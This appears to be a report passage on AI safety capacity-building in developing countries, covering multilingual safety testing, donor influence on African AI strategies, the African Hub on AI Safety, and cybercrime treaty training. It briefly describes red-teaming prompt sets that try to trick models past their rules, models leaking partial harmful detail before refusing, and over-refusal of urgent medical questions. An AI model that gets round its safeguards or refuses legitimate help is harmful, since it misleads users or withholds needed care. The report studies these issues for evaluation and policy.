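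Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and their safeguards may not fit local kinds of misuse, such as an East African scam that involves mobile money and a local language. A model can therefore do well on an English safety test and still be unsafe for most of a country's population.

The panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building offers a fairly cheap remedy. Countries can develop test sets with native speakers to check how systems perform locally, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that the panel advises testing in local languages and dialects before a public service uses a model. She also cites figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that 83 percent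 of its members have a body responsible for governing public-sector AI but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment. Donors that ask poorer states to test first may be asking for more than they require at home.

### Joint testing in ten languages

Kenya helped run a safety test in ten languages with eight richer partners: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

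In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the teams took 699 prompts from three existing test sets and produced more than 6,000 translations. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore used its open-source testing tool, Project Moonshot, to run them on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model marked the answers, then people who knew each language marked them again. Where the two marks differed, the human mark counted.

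On average, the human markers accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Protections in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. English did worse than several other languages on privacy. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category of harm, which a government would want to know before buying a Kiswahili chatbot.

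Kenya's reviewers also found problems that a safety score may not show. The models sometimes replied to Kiswahili prompts in English or in a mixture of the two languages, repeated the prompt, or answered a different question. In some answers, the models gave part of the harmful information before declining to give the rest.

The AI marker was useful but unreliable. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5 percent of answers in six languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Most often, they disagreed because the AI marker had accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. The AI marker also failed to recognise a Kiswahili refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), although Kiswahili was not one of the six languages.

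Translating the prompts also made some of them invalid. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, noted that one prompt depended on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada. The team advised the institutes to account for regional law and culture in the next test set. This is a practical example of norm localisation, since the reviewers kept the aim of the test but wanted to change the cases.

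The exercise had few reviewers for most languages and usually a single run. The Japanese team pointed out that reviewers could see the AI's marks before giving their own, which may have made them agree with the AI more often. Both models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Kenya's reviewers got practice judging a model's answers, which most of the courses for officials don't offer. But the exercise was about methods and provides no evidence that Kenyan agencies now buy or refuse AI systems differently.

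### How a health ministry might test a chatbot

Suppose an East African health ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions in Kiswahili about pregnancy and childhood illness. A donor offers it Moonshot, along with the Kiswahili prompts from the joint exercise. The test might go like this:

1. The ministry connects its chatbot to Moonshot and selects the prompts. Other people have already chosen the dangers. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 try to trick the model, 148 concern privacy, and 100 each concern intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Wrong medical advice is not a category.
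2. Moonshot sends the prompts and stores the answers. Singapore's team chose technical settings, such as how much the model's answers may vary, after some trial runs. A ministry without engineers will probably keep them.
3. An AI model marks the answers, following instructions that Singapore's team wrote. An answer passes if it is relevant and does not endorse, enable or encourage the harm in question. A refusal can pass as well. This is sensible for a question about money laundering, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss heavy bleeding in pregnancy could cost a life.
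4. Nurses who speak Kiswahili check the marks. The ministry has to insist on this step, because the AI marker can produce a score without them.
5. The ministry gets the percentage of acceptable answers and the percentage of refusals. If 90 percent of the answers are acceptable, it still has to decide whether to launch, because the joint exercise set no pass mark.

The ministry would have a respectable report on whether its chatbot helps wrongdoers, but it mostly needs to know whether the chatbot harms patients. Using a different tool would not solve this. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool, also needs someone to supply the questions and a scoring rule.

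The ministry can solve much of the problem by adding its own questions. Nurses and mothers could write them in the words patients actually use, including slang and mixtures of Kiswahili and English, and midwives could specify what a safe answer must contain. Two people could mark each answer without seeing the AI's mark. The ministry could decide in advance which failures would stop the launch, such as telling a woman with danger signs to stay at home. It should test the chatbot exactly as patients will use it, with its instructions and medical documents, since the UN panel advises evaluating the whole deployed system and not the model alone.

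Even if the chatbot gave no dangerous answers to 200 realistic questions, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. At 10,000 questions a month, the chatbot could give up to about 150 dangerous answers a month. The ministry would therefore also need a way for patients and clinics to report bad advice after the launch, and someone with the authority to switch the chatbot off.

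Some African safety tests already exist. *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, describes 4,216 tests from a public competition with 320 participants. The tests cover eight languages, and 7.7 percent concern unsafe medical advice, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. That makes about 325 medical tests, or roughly 40 per language if they are evenly spread. All the tests are attempts to make a model misbehave, so the ministry would still have to write the ordinary questions itself.

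### What else a country needs

Software is a small part of what researchers call AI assurance, the work of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. She recommends that developing countries do five things:

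1. Decide what needs assurance, starting with a national assessment of AI risks.
2. Choose suitable methods, such as audits, certification or tests of a model's answers.
3. Build the capacity to do the work, including skills, computing power, public understanding of AI and lasting funding.
4. Set the criteria through laws, norms or technical standards.
5. Cooperate with other countries to share knowledge and costs and to gain more say in international forums.

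A donated tool mainly helps with the second task. But it can also settle the first and fourth by default, if a ministry treats the tool's categories as its list of risks and the tool's marking rules as its standard. A country that assesses its own risks first can much more easily notice what a tool leaves out.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for a single ministry than one might expect from the best-known figures. Dias cites a large Stanford evaluation of 30 models, which cost $38,001 in access fees and took about 19,500 hours on specialised chips. A ministry testing one chatbot with a few hundred questions would need a tiny fraction of that. Skilled staff are harder to find, and they often emigrate for better pay. Dias puts initial public funding for AI trust and safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. Britain's AI safety institute alone was allocated $65 million in 2025.

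Other obstacles are legal and political. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, has had to use expensive methods to test AI safety without breaking data protection law or other countries' rules on keeping data within their borders. Dias also warns that developing countries may hesitate to require tests of foreign AI for fear of tariffs or other retaliation, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

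### Can open tools reduce dependence?

Critics can reasonably object that open tools replace dependence on a foreign supplier with dependence on foreign maintainers. Singapore and Britain decide what goes into the official versions of Moonshot and Inspect, and either could stop maintaining its tool. The AI marker may be a commercial model whose owner can raise the price or withdraw it. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". Safety tests could also be built without those communities in mind.

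Defenders reply that anyone can copy and change open code. The Digital Public Goods Alliance argues that open licences and common standards help users avoid lock-in to one supplier. The same is partly true of models with downloadable weights. The UN panel notes that with these models, sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel also found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

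Adapting a shared test to local conditions can take substantial work. A widely used bias test covered race, religion and gender but not caste, so evaluators in India adapted it. According to Dias, they checked the question templates by hand, removed or rewrote some and added others, and had people verify that the results made sense in India. They then translated the questions into seven Indian languages, checked the translations and devised new measures, all before running the first experiment. But India has far more software engineers and language researchers than most aid recipients. For a small ministry, the right to change the code may be of little use without money to hire someone who can.

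Changing a model also creates new risks. The panel warns that further training can weaken or remove the model's safeguards, and that the original producer can't monitor what happens next. A ministry that adapts a model to Kiswahili has to repeat the safety test afterwards, even if the original model passed.

The dependence objection therefore applies most to the model and least to the test. If Singapore stopped maintaining Moonshot, existing copies would still run for a while, and the ministry could move its questions to another tool. Nurses could mark a few hundred answers themselves instead of using the AI marker. Replacing the chatbot's underlying model would be much harder.

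Refusing foreign tools would not make a country independent either. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* points out that countries that cannot evaluate imported AI have to rely on safety evidence from elsewhere. Donors could reduce that reliance most cheaply by paying local people to write test questions and mark the answers. The panel found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any investment in AI capacity but currently receive the least money. A ministry with its own questions and trained markers can also test later chatbots from any supplier.

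## Do donors change which AI risks recipient governments take seriously?

Courses, advisers and test kits can teach officials about a risk without changing how much they worry about it. The most direct evidence on how recipient governments rank AI risks comes from *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), which examines what African governments have written and said about AI. The governments discussed economic growth a great deal, disinformation, privacy and bias to some extent, and structural risks very little. The study was not designed to measure donor influence, but its scores allow a rough test. Countries with German advisers score higher on safety, but the pattern is too fragile to attribute to the advisers.

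### How African governments talk about AI risk

Iluobe and Selvan used 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also used AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the African Union. They considered having software sort the texts by topic, but they had too few documents, in too many formats and languages, so they read each one in full and scored it by hand.

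Each strategy got four scores. Tone could be enthusiastic (AI is an opportunity), instrumental (AI is a tool that needs managing) or cautious (AI requires restraint). Development emphasis measured how far the document presents AI as a driver of economic change. The safety score measured how prominent risk and governance are, and framework depth measured how specific the document is about implementation, monitoring and enforcement.

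The speeches were sorted into three groups by posture. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine large economic ambitions with more serious discussion of risk.

The table combines their main scores. The second column, added here, marks the partners of FAIR Forward, the German programme that helped draft Rwanda's and Ghana's strategies.

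| Government | FAIR Forward partner | Strategy tone | Strategy safety | Speech safety | Speech posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Yes | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Kenya | Yes | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Rwanda | Yes | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| South Africa | Yes | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
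| Uganda | Yes | Not scored | Not scored | Low | Development Champion |
| Benin | No | Instrumental | Low | Not scored | Not scored |
| Côte d'Ivoire | No | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| Egypt | No | Enthusiastic | Low | Not scored | Not scored |
| Ethiopia | No | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| Mauritania | No | Instrumental | Low | Not scored | Not scored |
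| Morocco | No | Cautious | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | No | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
| Senegal | No | Enthusiastic | Low | Not scored | Not scored |
| Zambia | No | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development Champion |
| African Union | Not applicable | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |

The other two strategy scores barely vary. Every strategy except Mauritania's had "substantive" framework depth, and all 14 scored high on development emphasis. Nigeria, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. In the speeches, only Morocco scored below high on development.

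When governments discussed risk, they mostly focused on disinformation, data privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. Morocco discussed the dangers of advanced AI the most. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion anywhere of concentrated power, democratic erosion, dependence on foreign technology or increasingly capable frontier systems.

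### Inconsistencies in the scoring

The essay is inconsistent in several details. The introduction mentions strategies from twelve countries, but the methods section and the table include thirteen. Ethiopia's strategy scores medium-high on safety, but the discussion groups Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that focus much more on adoption. Iluobe and Selvan may have been thinking of Ethiopia's speeches, which scored low. Nigeria's strategy scores high, but the discussion puts Nigeria in an "intermediate" group.

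Kenya's case matters more for the main finding. Iluobe and Selvan praise Kenya's strategy for identifying "data colonialism" and "platform power", but in a passage about near-term risks. By their own definitions, dependence on foreign technology and the concentration of power in a few companies are structural risks. Kenya's government had therefore raised at least one structural risk, and arguably two.

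Readers cannot check how often this happened, because the tables give a single safety score that combines proximate and structural risks. Iluobe and Selvan also do not report how often two people scoring the same document agreed. They conclude that governments seemingly give structural risks "no attention at all", but this claim is stronger than their findings support and hard to reconcile with their description of Morocco.

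The broader pattern is still believable. Ghana's strategy, for example, proposes a lab to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without listing AGI as a risk. But "nearly absent" probably describes the fear of losing control of advanced AI better than the fear of depending on foreign companies.

### A rough test of donor influence

All four FAIR Forward partners with scored strategies (Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa) scored medium or higher on safety. Of the nine other countries, only Ethiopia, Morocco and Nigeria did. This calculation is the reference's own and does not appear in the essay.

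Fisher's exact test, a standard method for very small samples, shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. There are 715 ways to pick four countries out of thirteen, and in 35 of them all four come from the seven countries that scored medium or higher. If partnership had nothing to do with the scores, the chance of a result this favourable to the partners would therefore be 35 in 715, or about 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the 15 ways in which all four partners score low, which raises the figure to about 0.07.

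These numbers are borderline and highly sensitive to small changes. One useful check is the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores 135 countries on their frameworks, institutions and safeguards. According to Financial Nigeria, the six African countries above the global average were Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. Iluobe and Selvan had scored Egypt's and Benin's strategies low on safety, while Rwanda and South Africa were not among the six.

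| Version of the test | Partners | Others | One-sided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy scores as published | 4 of 4 | 3 of 9 | 0.05 |
| Ethiopia counted as low | 4 of 4 | 2 of 9 | 0.02 |
| Ghana and Rwanda counted as one case | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 0.09 |
| Cut-off raised to medium-high | 3 of 4 | 3 of 9 | 0.22 |
| Speech scores, with Uganda | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Above average in the 2026 Index | 2 of 4 | 4 of 9 | 0.66 |

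The test assumes that each country is independent, but Ghana and Rwanda shared consultants and some identical wording, so it is reasonable to count them as one case. The cut-off at "medium" was also chosen after the scores were known, and South Africa only just reaches it. The Index covers much more than safety, so it is only a rough check. Still, if German advice had a strong effect, the result should hold under more of these changes.

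### Why the gap would not prove influence anyway

Even with a hundred countries, a gap like this could arise without any donor changing anyone's mind. GIZ, which runs FAIR Forward, did not pick its partners at random. Rwanda's ministry had asked for an AI policy before GIZ's contractors helped write one. Governments that seek advice on AI policy may already care more about the risks, and an agency looking for promising partners will tend to choose them.

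Language may matter too. All five African partners use English in government. Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mauritania and Senegal, where officials commonly work in French, all scored low. Officials who read English have easier access to most of the literature on AI safety, whether or not they have a German adviser.

Donors help write the strategies that are scored. If a donor's adviser drafts a chapter on bias and the ministry leaves it in, the country's safety score rises even if no official has read the chapter. A score based on the strategy's text therefore cannot show whether the concern about bias is the government's or only the adviser's.

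The other nine countries are also an imperfect comparison group. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation with Canadian and British funding, led UNESCO readiness assessments in nine African countries and advised on national AI policies. Egypt had support from the European Union and still scored low. Nigeria, which is outside FAIR Forward, rose 42 places to 38th in the 2026 Index, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026). Its minister, Bosun Tijani, credited deliberate efforts to build AI that fits the country's own development priorities. Ministers have an interest in giving such explanations, but FAIR Forward was not responsible for the rise.

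### Strategies and speeches

Ministers' speeches partly avoid the drafting problem, since foreign consultants are less likely to write them than the strategies. Among the nine countries with scores for both, safety scored lower in the speeches than in the strategy in four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), higher in South Africa, and the same in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Morocco and Zambia.

The scores show no sign that concern about AI safety is especially superficial among FAIR Forward's partners. If donors were inserting safety chapters that ministers then ignored, the partners' scores should drop the most between written frameworks and speeches. Ghana and Rwanda each fell by one step, Kenya's score did not change, and South Africa's speeches scored higher than its written framework. Ethiopia and Nigeria, which are not partners, each fell by two steps.

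Uganda does not fit easily with the idea that the adviser has influence. It has been a FAIR Forward partner like the others, but its speeches scored low on safety. However, the sample has only 35 statements from ten countries and the African Union, about three each, so a single speech to investors could decide a country's score. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some material because of language and translation problems, and they acknowledge that what governments say in public depends on the occasion.

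### Growth, companies and the donors' own message

Iluobe and Selvan start with a simpler explanation for the neglect of safety, that poor countries have more urgent problems and will attend to it once they are richer. They quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacked basic electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, drew the opposite lesson about AI but was no more worried about it: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

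Some object that governments cannot sensibly postpone dealing with disinformation, surveillance and job losses, because these have already arrived. This is a good argument for addressing proximate risks, but a weaker one for spending scarce staff time on structural risks. A finance minister could accept it fully and still leave the control of advanced AI to the countries that build it.

The desire for growth also cannot explain the differences between countries, because they all share it. Morocco's and Nigeria's strategies scored high on both development and safety, so a government that wants growth can evidently also be cautious if it chooses to.

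Experience at home may explain more than donor influence does. Bias and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit existing regulators' work, and deepfakes can damage politicians directly. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. In Ghana, OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about the presidential election. Politicians in either country could have learned to fear disinformation without taking a foreign course. Few voters are pressing them about advanced AI. In a national survey of 3,095 people in South Africa, about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

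Companies are another possible influence. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh arguing that large technology firms shape which issues governments prioritize. Firms have many opportunities to do this in Africa. Google, for example, paid for a course on the economics of AI in Africa and worked with the Global Center on AI Governance on training for data protection authorities. Officials also read the news, and media researchers found that hype and Western values were shaping African coverage of AI (allAfrica, *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*).

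But investment does not predict the scores very well. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya in 2024, and Microsoft has made a large commitment to South Africa. Both governments are still classed as Governance Advocates based on their speeches. If companies are promoting optimism about AI, some of their largest customers have not fully accepted it. To test properly whether companies influence governments' views, researchers would need to compare what firms told particular officials with what those officials later said.

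The donors' message may best explain the low attention to structural risks. When the Canadian funder IDRC and Britain announced a new African centre for AI safety in 2025, the British minister Kanishka Narayan said that AI could "fuel growth, build trust and transform lives", according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. An IDRC vice-president spoke of "responsible scaling". IDRC has also put 8.4 million Canadian dollars into widening African researchers' access to computing power, according to its *Africa Compute Initiative*. All of this may be good policy, but it would do little to make a government worry about losing control of AI.

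This makes the strategies hard to interpret. A recipient government that copied its donors perfectly would write enthusiastically about growth, include a decent chapter on bias and privacy, and skip the control of advanced AI. A government that ignored its donors and followed its own interests could easily write the same thing. The absence of structural risks from the strategies therefore can't show that donors lack influence, because most donors have barely tried to promote concern about them.

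### The African Hub: foreign money and local priorities

A centre that a foreign government funds specifically for AI safety should offer a better test. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town in September 2025. The university's AI Initiative runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, and IDRC and the British foreign ministry pay for it through the AI4D programme. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) follows convention in defining "AI safety" as technical work to make systems reliable and avoid new harms, and "AI security" as defending systems against deliberate attack.

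The Hub's leaders have chosen different problems from those that dominate the field in Britain or California. At the launch, Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI Initiative, said that existential risks were important but that AI's effects on peace and security in Africa had received far less attention. Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, reports that Shock wanted urgent study of election disinformation, surveillance and the labour market. Emily Middleton, a British official, named the digital divide, technology-enabled violence against women, and training data that does not represent Africa, rather than pushing the discussion towards frontier models.

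Much of the Hub's current work is about harm to women and girls. Its researchers are working with community organisations to build a register of AI harms from a "decolonial feminist" perspective. AI4D's *Call for Expressions of Interest* invited people from Africa, Asia and Latin America to three online sessions between August and October 2026 to develop the register, recommendations for redress and a draft framework for reporting incidents. Incident reporting is an AI safety norm in the strict sense, and developers of frontier models also want versions of it. The people drafting this framework start from abuse such as fake sexual images, so it may record harms that an engineer's version would miss.

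This is close to norm localisation as Acharya describes it. The Hub keeps the practice of recording failures and attaches it to a cause that African women's groups already support. It is unclear whether governments will use the resulting register of harms.

The Hub also plans some technical work. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists a planned technical safety course in the mathematics department, workshops on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and a course in AI diplomacy for African policymakers. The Hub offers research places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. According to AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition*, it is also a partner in a $10,000 prize for African safety tools, shared between community monitoring of harms and locally suitable safety tests.

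A second group of funders wants to influence the research more directly. The university's AI Initiative also hosted a fellowship in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy concerned with humanity's long-term survival, among the fellowship's backers. An appeal for donations to the programme, Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, was unusually frank about its aims, which included "Shape the African AI safety research agenda" and informing the Hub's research direction.

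At about $20,500 per fellow, a full cohort of 15 would cost roughly $308,000. That is little money by the standards of AI philanthropy, but it could have a large effect in a field with so few African researchers. So far, the Hub's published projects look much more like what Shock and the community groups asked for than like a long-termist research programme. If its output shifts towards the control of advanced AI after a few cohorts, outside money will be one plausible reason and the growing capability of AI will be another.

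### The African safety agenda: borrowed categories and new risks

Researchers can also use a foreign framework to organize their own concerns. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 25 researchers, does this with three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. AI4D funded the paper, and one of the 25 researchers works for IDRC.

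They added a good deal that the original categories did not suggest:

- **Foreign control.** American and Chinese companies supply much of the continent's cloud computing, so a state may lose control of its data and infrastructure. The paper recalls allegations, which China denied, that surveillance cameras had been used to spy on the African Union's headquarters.
- **Armed groups.** Boko Haram, al-Shabaab and others could use open models for propaganda or seize AI-enabled weapons. Private military companies such as Wagner may use AI without oversight.
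- **Lost routes out of poverty.** Automation threatens call centres and other outsourced work, which contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy.
- **Waste and water.** Discarded AI hardware may end up in places like Accra's Agbogbloshie dump, and data centres may compete with farmers for water.
- **Language and culture.** Companies may support only the commercially attractive African languages and create a new hierarchy among them.

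The term "loss of control" shows how much an idea can change as it spreads. In Bengio's report, it refers to AI systems escaping human control and is listed under malfunctions. Segun and colleagues use it in a heading under malicious use, where they discuss military drones, mercenaries and terrorists hijacking weapons. In Acharya's terms, this probably prunes too much, because it drops the original danger. A government could carry out everything in that passage and still be unprepared for an AI agent that ignores instructions.

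They were certainly aware of the original problem, since their definition of AI safety includes existential risks and they cite Anthropic's research on models acting against the companies that deploy them. But the citation supports a remark about the limits of language models, which follows a discussion of unreliable teaching tools and scarce local data.

The paper also complicates Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion, because one of its central concerns is dependence on a few foreign companies, which is a structural risk. African experts are evidently thinking about structural risks, although mostly about who will own and control AI rather than whether anyone can control it. Governments might take up that concern more readily because it fits their existing belief in sovereignty.

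Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African states in the first Global Index showed any activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. That count includes work by universities and campaigners, so the number of active governments may be lower. Only Kenya had evidence of activity in all three areas the Index examined: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government.

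To change this, they propose basing AI policy on human rights, founding an African AI safety institute, teaching the public about AI, building a warning system for disinformation with tests in at least 25 African languages, and holding an annual African Union forum on AI safety. The institute would test local models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. Evaluating frontier models would bring back some of the technical concerns that the list of risks leaves out.

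It is difficult to say whose agenda this is. The African Union had already called for an annual safety conference in its 2024 strategy, so the idea for the forum did not originate with a Canadian funder. But Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, was a lead drafter of that strategy, co-wrote the safety agenda and co-leads the Hub. The Center also produces the Global Index and serves as secretariat for the network of African and Asian policymakers that GIZ helped to create. As with the ecologists who shaped the cleanup of the Mediterranean, the same small group of experts advises, drafts and assesses. Foreign money keeps much of this going, but Africans make many of the choices, so the Center's work does not divide neatly into donor priorities and local ones.

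### A before-and-after comparison

Researchers could learn much more by following the same governments over time. They would need a programme with a known start date and a specific risk in its syllabus, such as loss of human oversight. They could then compare governments that joined early with similar ones that applied but joined later:

1. Collect documents from at least two years before the programme and three years after it. Include budget speeches, parliamentary debates, audit reports and purchasing rules, which donors rarely help to write. Analyse donor-assisted strategies separately.
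2. Remove country names, dates and mentions of donors where possible. Have two people score every document without knowing which governments took part, and publish how often they agree.
3. Score loss of human oversight, concentrated power, foreign dependence and proximate risks separately.
4. Compare the changes in the two groups. If the share of documents that seriously discuss oversight rises from 5 to 20 percent among participants and from 5 to 15 percent among the others, the programme can claim at most 5 points of the increase.
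5. Check a risk that the programme did not teach, such as electronic waste. If attention to that rises just as much, participants have probably become more interested in AI generally.
6. Interview the officials who drafted the relevant passages and ask to see earlier drafts.
7. Look for action as well as words. Did the government pay for tests, or give an official the power to stop a system?

That final step matters because written commitments to responsible AI are already common. Financial Nigeria reports that responsible-AI content in official frameworks in the global South had risen to 88 percent by the second edition of the Index, but 78 percent of those frameworks were non-binding.

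The Global Index could provide part of the baseline. Its first edition covers evidence from November 2021 to November 2023, and the second covers November 2023 to September 2025, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Both periods fall almost entirely before the Hub opened and before the African Development Bank's online courses began in September 2026. A third edition could show what happened afterwards. The Index would be a less useful baseline for FAIR Forward, which was already training policymakers in 2021.

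Researchers should not simply subtract one edition's scores from the other's, because the Global Center on AI Governance changed its measurement framework between them. It planned to release the underlying evidence, so an independent team could score both editions by the same rules. Independence would be important because the Center both compiles the Index and helps run the Hub.

A larger sample would also help. The Africa AI Governance Index covers all 54 African states, according to Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap*, but even that may be too few to detect a modest effect. If 8 of 12 participating governments paid more attention to a risk, compared with 3 of 12 others, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about 0.05 one-sided and 0.10 two-sided. Researchers would do better to include Asian and Latin American governments, or to compare ministries within a country, since there are more of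 them and they share the same president, whose enthusiasm for AI could otherwise affect the results.

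## What did cybersecurity capacity-building achieve?

AI capacity-building is too new for researchers to have followed its recipients for long, but donors have been helping governments fight cybercrime for more than 20 years. The best-documented programmes promote a treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Between 2013 and 2025, the number of states with most of the treaty's offences in their criminal law nearly doubled. Training probably contributed to the increase, although the published figures can't show how much. Several governments that received help have also used cybercrime laws against their critics.

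### A treaty, a committee and a training office

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, drew up the *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). Its preamble calls for "a common criminal policy" and closer international cooperation. Countries that join the convention must criminalise hacking, damaging data and computer fraud. They must also give investigators specific powers over electronic evidence, such as ordering a company to preserve its records, with safeguards for human rights. They have to help with each other's investigations, partly through contact points that are available 24 hours a day.

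Suppose a police officer in Tonga is investigating a fraud and the evidence is on a server in Germany. The company that runs the server may delete the records within weeks, long before a formal request has passed through both countries' justice ministries. Because both countries are members, Tonga's contact point can call its German counterpart and ask for the records to be preserved until the request arrives.

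The members meet in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which reviews how they apply the treaty and publishes guidance. A separate Cybercrime Programme Office opened in Bucharest in 2014 to run the training. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Office had 47 staff and had supported about 2,700 activities for some 140 countries.

A government interested in joining can ask the Office to help it revise its criminal law. If the existing members then invite it to join, the Office gives it priority for help beyond legislation, as it does for members. Its officials start attending committee meetings, sometimes at the Office's expense, and hear what other countries find difficult. Those difficulties become topics for new courses. In 2025, for example, the committee set up a working group on AI while the Office ran workshops on using AI in investigations.

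Teaching and rewards therefore work together. A country gets some help for showing interest and more for committing itself, and membership is useful even to a government that doesn't care about the norm. But each new member adds to the demand for training, and the Council of Europe (2025) reported that its funding was already too low to meet that demand.

### The GLACY projects

The EU and the Council of Europe started Global Action on Cybercrime (GLACY) in November 2013 with €3.35 million for three years. Its seven priority countries were Mauritius, Morocco, the Philippines, Senegal, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Tonga.

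Much of the money went on teaching local people to teach others. In Mauritius, 18 judges, prosecutors and police officers took a trainers' course in January 2015, and by the end of August local trainers were running the country's first judicial course on cybercrime. Trainers in the Philippines gave their first national course in March 2015. Fifteen months later, the project and the Philippine justice department held five courses meant for 165 judges, prosecutors, public lawyers and investigators. This result is more durable than those reported for most AI courses for officials.

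Cybil Portal's *GLACY (Global Action Cybercrime)*, an entry in an international database of cyber projects, credits GLACY with contributing to four of the seven countries joining the treaty: Sri Lanka in 2015, Senegal in 2016, and the Philippines and Morocco in 2018. Five actually joined after the project began, because Tonga also joined in May 2017. Mauritius had joined in the month the project began. South Africa signed the treaty in 2001 but had not ratified it by the end of 2025.

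Tonga shows why five out of seven isn't strong evidence. The Council of Europe's *Tonga joins the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2017) reports that Tonga became a GLACY priority country in 2014, when it asked to join the treaty. GLACY may well have helped Tonga finish joining, but it can't have given Tonga the idea. The Council had also been working with Tonga since 2010, so earlier help may have played a part.

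Officials in these countries gave practical reasons for joining. Tonga's deputy prime minister, Siaosi Sovaleni, said criminals were exploiting the fast internet connection the country had gained in 2013. *PH now a member of Budapest convention on Cybercrime*, an announcement by Philippine senator Loren Legarda, quoted the justice secretary as saying membership would "level the playing field" with foreign counterparts. It also cited the country's role as a hub for livestreamed child abuse, which often has customers abroad.

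The donors kept funding the work after the first three years, which is unusual. GLACY+ ran from 2016 to February 2024 with €18.89 million, according to the Council of Europe's *Project Summary* (2022). Its successor, GLACY-e, has €13.3 million and runs to December 2028, according to the Council's *Project Summary* (2025). The three projects will have cost about €36 million over 15 years, less than 2 percent of the $3 billion that António Guterres wants for a Global Fund on AI.

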